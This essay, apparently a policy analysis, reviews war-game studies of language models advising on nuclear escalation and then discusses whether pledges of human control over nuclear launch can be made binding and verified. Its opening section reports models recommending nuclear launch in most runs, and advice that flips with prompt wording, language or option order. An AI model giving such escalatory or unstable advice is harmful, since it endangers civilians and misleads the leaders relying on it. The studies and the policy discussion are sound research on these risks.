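*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much the wording of instructions can change a model's advice. Nine models advised a country on a single move against an opponent that could not retaliate, and launching a nuclear weapon always won. The instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or morality. Five models recommended launching in most runs in every version tested. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 93 per cent of runs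 in English, but in only 17 per cent with the same instructions in Japanese.

In another version, where the country was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs. That rose to 93 per cent after Touchent added an order, unrelated to nuclear strategy, to write out all its analysis in English. The increase is good evidence that small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's advice. The percentages themselves are a poor guide to what a model would advise in a real crisis, because Touchent set up the game so that launching was the winning move.

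*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a larger and less artificial test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers made real countries the decision-makers. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, conventional threats or force, or nuclear threats or force. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. The share of answers with either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 to 23 per cent.

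| Study | Models | Test | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | Eight countries over 14 days | Rare |
| Elbaum and Panter | 1 | The same game, simplified | About six actions in ten games; none with the de-escalation prompt |
| Payne | 3 | 21 games between two countries | Tactical weapons in 95% of games |
| Touchent | 9 | One move, where launching always wins | 0 to 100% of runs, depending on the model, situation and language |
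| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | One multiple-choice answer at a time | Under 2% of escalation answers |

The gap between Payne's 95 per cent and the 2 per cent in Jensen and colleagues' study is smaller than it looks, because Payne counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 decisions in each game. If each decision independently had a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, almost half of the games would include nuclear use. The remaining difference probably comes from the deadlines, the rewards for escalating and each side's reactions to the other.

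None of these tests reproduces a command system. A model in Payne's game acts as the leader, while a model at a headquarters might summarise reports for officers who also have other sources. Jensen and colleagues left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information, and had no human answers for comparison. They also warn that a working system with its own instructions, documents and tools could behave differently from the models they tested. Newer versions have replaced the models in Payne's study.

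Researchers disagree about what to do with such games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), who ran their own game with AI leaders of two nuclear-armed states, say that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation and want research to find out. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) argues that no war game run with language models should inform military plans or crisis decisions without a safety case that others can audit. A model that plays a country and also decides what happens next can produce events that make its own advice work. Matlin would use the games only to look for faults in AI advisers, and the games have already revealed some.

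The models' most relevant fault for a president is inconsistency. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. But the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often.

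A president who received one of those answers would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. The staff could ask the question many times and report the disagreement, but someone would have to require this in advance, and the president would need time to hear it.

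## Whether a promise of human control can be made binding and checked

All five nuclear-weapon states have said publicly that people control their nuclear weapons or the decision to use them, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. None of these governments has clearly accepted a legal duty to other countries to keep that control, or agreed to let anyone check it. States could do one without the other, by signing a binding treaty that nobody can verify or by letting outsiders check a promise that has no legal force.

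The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes several statements made in 2026, including one in Russia's national report to the Review Conference. In February India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control", a clearer pledge than anything in India's 2025 reply to the UN. In May, in its national report for the Review Conference, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop. That removed much of the doubt about whether it still accepted the promise in Biden's 2022 posture review.

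### What each legal form would do

| Form | Whom it binds | What other states can do about a breach | Could it cover India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National declaration | The government that makes it, usually only politically | Protest | Yes, if each makes its own |
| Domestic law | That country's officials | Almost nothing, though its own courts or legislature might act | Yes, if each passes one |
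| Joint statement by the five | The five, politically | Protest, or raise it when the five meet | No |
| NPT outcome document | The NPT's parties, politically | Criticise the state at the next review | Not in practice |
| General Assembly resolution | Nobody, because it is a recommendation | Criticise the state, or adopt another resolution | Yes, if the Assembly addresses all nine |
| Treaty | The states that join | Allege a breach of international law, suspend the treaty or leave it | Only those that join |

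A treaty is the only form of promise here that reliably creates a legal duty to other countries, but that duty would be hard to enforce. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and in 2016 the Court dismissed those three cases without considering whether the states had done anything wrong.

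The usual remedy for an arms control violation is to respond in kind. If one side builds more missiles than a treaty allows, the other can suspend the treaty and build more too, and fear of that response helps deter both sides from cheating. This works badly for a promise of human control, because if Russia handed its launch decision to a computer, the United States would gain nothing by doing the same.

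An outcome document depends on each government's continuing goodwill. At the 2005 Review Conference, for example, the United States declined to reaffirm disarmament steps it had accepted in 2000, and other parties could do little but complain.

A joint statement by the five would be quicker to negotiate than a treaty, but they have hardly started. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, reported that an official dialogue on nuclear risk among experts from the five countries, running since 2009, did not cover AI and nuclear weapons. A statement open to all countries could also include those outside the NPT. Pakistan has never joined the Treaty, but it endorsed the 2024 Seoul Blueprint, which promises human control over every critical step.

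Domestic law has an advantage over international commitments because people inside the state may have permission to see the secret systems. American congressional committees can demand classified briefings and cut off funding. Section 1638, the existing US provision, gives them little to enforce, but a spending ban would give them more. Foreign governments would still have to trust the committees, and a similar law would mean much less in a country whose legislature never challenges its leader.

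The talks on autonomous weapons set a discouraging precedent for a treaty. In November 2026, after years of discussion, governments agreed to keep talking but did not settle whether any future rules would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Nuclear command is more secret than most autonomous weapons, and far fewer states control it.

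### Why inspectors would struggle with software

Arms control has relied mostly on checking objects that are hard to hide. New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each a year, and satellites watched the missile silos between visits. Kimball, speaking for the Arms Control Association in July 2026, proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states freeze their long-range launchers at current numbers. He said they could check such a freeze more easily by remote means. He put the totals at fewer than 800 each for Russia and the United States, about 550 for China, including empty silos, and about 96 for France and the United Kingdom together. Stored warheads are harder to count, and New START did not limit them.

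A government could replace a computer program in minutes, restore the approved version before an inspection and change it again afterwards, whereas a new silo takes months to build and will still be there when the inspectors return.

A digital fingerprint would help a little. Software can turn any program into a short string of characters that almost certainly changes if someone alters the program. Inspectors could compare the installed version's string with an agreed version's, without reading the code. But they would have to trust the computer that produced the string and believe that their hosts had shown them every computer that mattered. Each security update would also require a new comparison.

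Even a perfect match wouldn't establish that a person was in control. The same warning program could run in a room where three officers examine every alert, or in one where a single officer has orders to pass everything on. If the program had learned from data, inspectors couldn't predict everything it would do, even with a complete copy. An enemy who obtained that copy could use it to look for false signals that the program would accept as real.

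Inspectors would have a better chance of verifying hardware. Kimball wants AI that assists early warning to stay physically disconnected from the authority to launch. A government could let foreign engineers examine a launch console that requires two people to turn keys, and check that no circuit bypasses the keys, without revealing how the government detects missiles. That inspection might not uncover a reserve system elsewhere, and it would not show what advice a president receives before ordering a launch.

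### What partial measures would show

A published doctrine shows what a government is willing to commit to publicly. It doesn't show what happens at a warning centre, but a change in wording can reflect a change in policy. In 2022 the US Department of Defense promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions, which required a person at every critical step. The 2026 American report promises one "for informing and executing" them. Officials may have cut "all actions critical to" only to shorten the sentence, or they may now think that one person somewhere in the warning process is enough.

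Another government would have to ask which it is, and the main value of national reports is that other states can question them. States lost one chance to do so when the Review Conference failed. Outsiders could compare the answers with later answers, budgets and leaks. This would not prove that an answer was true, and a refusal to answer would be hard to interpret because an honest government also has secrets to protect.

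States could also tell each other how they test their systems, including whether officers practise with false alarms, whether separate programs process data from separate sensors, and who can stop a faulty system from entering service. A country with careless procedures might learn better ones from a rival. But a government could describe a rigorous test without disclosing that its own system had failed it.

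Nikita Gryazin, in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), suggests that countries start by voluntarily sharing their principles for human control and notifying each other of exercises that involve autonomous systems. His model is the Vienna Document, under which European states, the United States and Canada exchange information about their conventional forces and consult when tension rises. Its record is mixed. In February 2022 Ukraine used it to ask Russia about the troops gathering near the border. Russia did not answer, which gave some warning of the invasion but did not prevent it.

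Agreed definitions would make it easier to say when a government had broken its word, which is now almost impossible, though they would not show what any country does in practice. The American military's 2012 definition of a human in the loop, quoted by the Arms Control Association, requires an operator to select and authorise specific targets. It was written for weapons and is little help in judging a warning system. Gryazin offers a better starting point for judging AI advice to leaders, saying that they should know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. A president with six minutes to decide and a single AI assessment would probably not meet that standard, even if he gave the order himself.

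Crisis channels do not depend on verification in the same way. If a faulty program moved missile units onto alert, a hotline would let one leader tell another that the alert was a mistake. The other leader might not believe it, and the call would not show whether people or machines controlled the launch. Still, it could give both sides time to look at other evidence. Gryazin wants governments to test existing hotlines regularly, create them where none exist and agree on procedures for incidents involving AI. When trust is lowest, a crisis channel probably helps more than any of the other measures.

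### The proposals of July and September 2026

More than 200 people met at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence near Rome, from 14 to 16 July 2026 to discuss AI and nuclear war. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) lists Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them. Their declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), states that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The participants also called for a treaty prohibiting the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, so that people keep meaningful control.

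"Reckless" is a weak basis for a treaty because every government will consider its own integration careful. The participants did not define the term, name the states that should negotiate or explain how anyone would check compliance. They were more specific about other ways to reduce the danger, asking nuclear-armed states to lower alert levels, give leaders more time, stop planning to launch on warning and prevent cyber operations against nuclear command systems.

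They also asked for fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines whether someone could manipulate its nuclear forces or take control of them without authorization. Gryazin proposes that states repeat these reviews as the technology changes, and check whether corrupted data could get through and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. Because a state can conduct these reviews alone and in secret, it needs no agreement with a rival, but the rival learns at most that a review took place.

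Kimball set out a more detailed plan at the same meeting. He called the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient", and asked all nuclear-armed states to commit, through coordinated action or a binding agreement, to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. These states would also build automatic barriers, or "firebreaks", into their command systems to block any step towards nuclear use or escalation without human approval. AI would not choose targets for nuclear war plans or revise them during a nuclear war. Each state would report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools it uses and the precautions it takes. Because the plan addresses all nuclear-armed states, it could include the four outside the NPT.

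Kimball (2026) repeated much of this in September in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* but addressed the "major" nuclear-armed states. He now proposed technical talks on firebreaks and added independent audits, but did not say who would conduct the audits. Domestic auditors could see more, while foreign auditors would be more convincing to a rival but are much less likely to be given access.

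Engineers could more plausibly demonstrate the firebreaks than any other part of Kimball's plan, at least where the firebreaks are physical. These would guard against a machine launching weapons without permission, which hardly any government says it wants. His proposed ban on AI targeting addresses the likelier problem of a leader approving targets that software has chosen, but outsiders could hardly check compliance, because a finished target list looks the same whether people or software drew it up.

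### Whether an unchecked norm is empty

Sceptics can argue that a promise nobody can check carries no information. A government that has automated its launch system has good reason to sign, because refusing would draw attention to it. If such governments sign as readily as those that have kept human control, rivals cannot use a signature to tell them apart.

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on "equally". Suppose, purely for illustration, that a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a government keeps people in control. If every honest government would sign but only 80 per cent of dishonest ones would, a signature raises that chance to

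1 ÷ (1 + 0.8) ≈ 56 per cent.

If signatories also had to answer detailed questions every year, and only half of the dishonest governments would risk signing, the figure would rise to 67 per cent. So reporting can make a promise more informative even without inspections, though 67 per cent would hardly reassure a planner preparing for the worst.

Supporters of a norm reply that it can also work inside a government. An engineer can cite a published policy when refusing to remove a human check, and an officer who discovers a breach can report it. Journalists sometimes discover breaches too. Danwatch learned about the Russian command bunker from procurement records, but purchases of steel and cable could not show whether the system inside was in automatic mode.

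They can also point to norms that have shaped conduct without inspections, such as the one against nuclear testing. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, but several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, so it has never entered into force and its on-site inspections can't begin. Yet from the Indian and Pakistani tests of May 1998 until the 2026 Review Conference, the only known nuclear explosions were North Korea's six. India and Pakistan stopped testing although neither has signed the treaty.

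This is good evidence that a norm can restrain states that have accepted no legal ban. It is much weaker evidence that states would rarely breach a norm when the breach can't be detected, because a government that secretly tested a large nuclear weapon would expect others to find out. A worldwide network of sensors monitors for nuclear explosions and detected all six North Korean tests.

The norm against nuclear testing is most disputed for very small tests, which are the hardest to detect. The United States has accused Russia of conducting such tests, which break the treaty's standard of no nuclear yield. At the Review Conference, the American, British and French delegations endorsed work on detecting tests of any size, according to the Arms Control Association's *What the NPT RevCon Tells Us About the Nuclear Disarmament Deficit* (2026). Automating a launch decision is more like a very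 small test than a large one, because it produces no signal that a distant sensor could pick up.

States are also more likely to keep a promise when they give up little by doing so. The United States and Russia had already carried out most of the world's nuclear tests and could maintain their weapons without more, so they gave up fairly little by stopping. A leader who wants power over the launch anyway also gives up little by keeping a person in charge of it. Slower warning software or less help with targeting could be a serious disadvantage in a war, and the testing example gives little reason to expect an unchecked norm to keep states to those limits.

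### The First Committee and the ban treaty conference

RSIS noted that Resolution 80/23 put AI in nuclear command on the First Committee's agenda for autumn 2026. It is unclear whether the Committee approved a new resolution on the subject in October or November, or how states voted if it did. A second resolution would not be binding either, but a change of vote by even one nuclear-armed state would be significant, since none supported the first.

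In the declaration from their first Review Conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. They also warned that AI and other new technologies in command and early-warning systems "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons", according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report. Their concern with early warning went further than Guterres's sentence in April, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

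The declaration addresses all nine nuclear-armed states, including the four that an NPT document would not cover. But all nine boycotted the conference, and none is among the 75 states that have joined the treaty. A nuclear-armed state that joined would have to take its weapons off operational status immediately and then destroy them, so it would have no weapons ready for a person or a machine to launch.

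Another 26 countries that have signed but not ratified the treaty attended, along with 46 observers. Melissa Parke, head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had influenced the nuclear powers even in their absence. She cited a new British inquiry into nuclear test veterans and a wider French compensation law for test victims, both from the previous two weeks. The timing is only weak evidence that the conference caused either, and neither concerns who or what decides on a launch.
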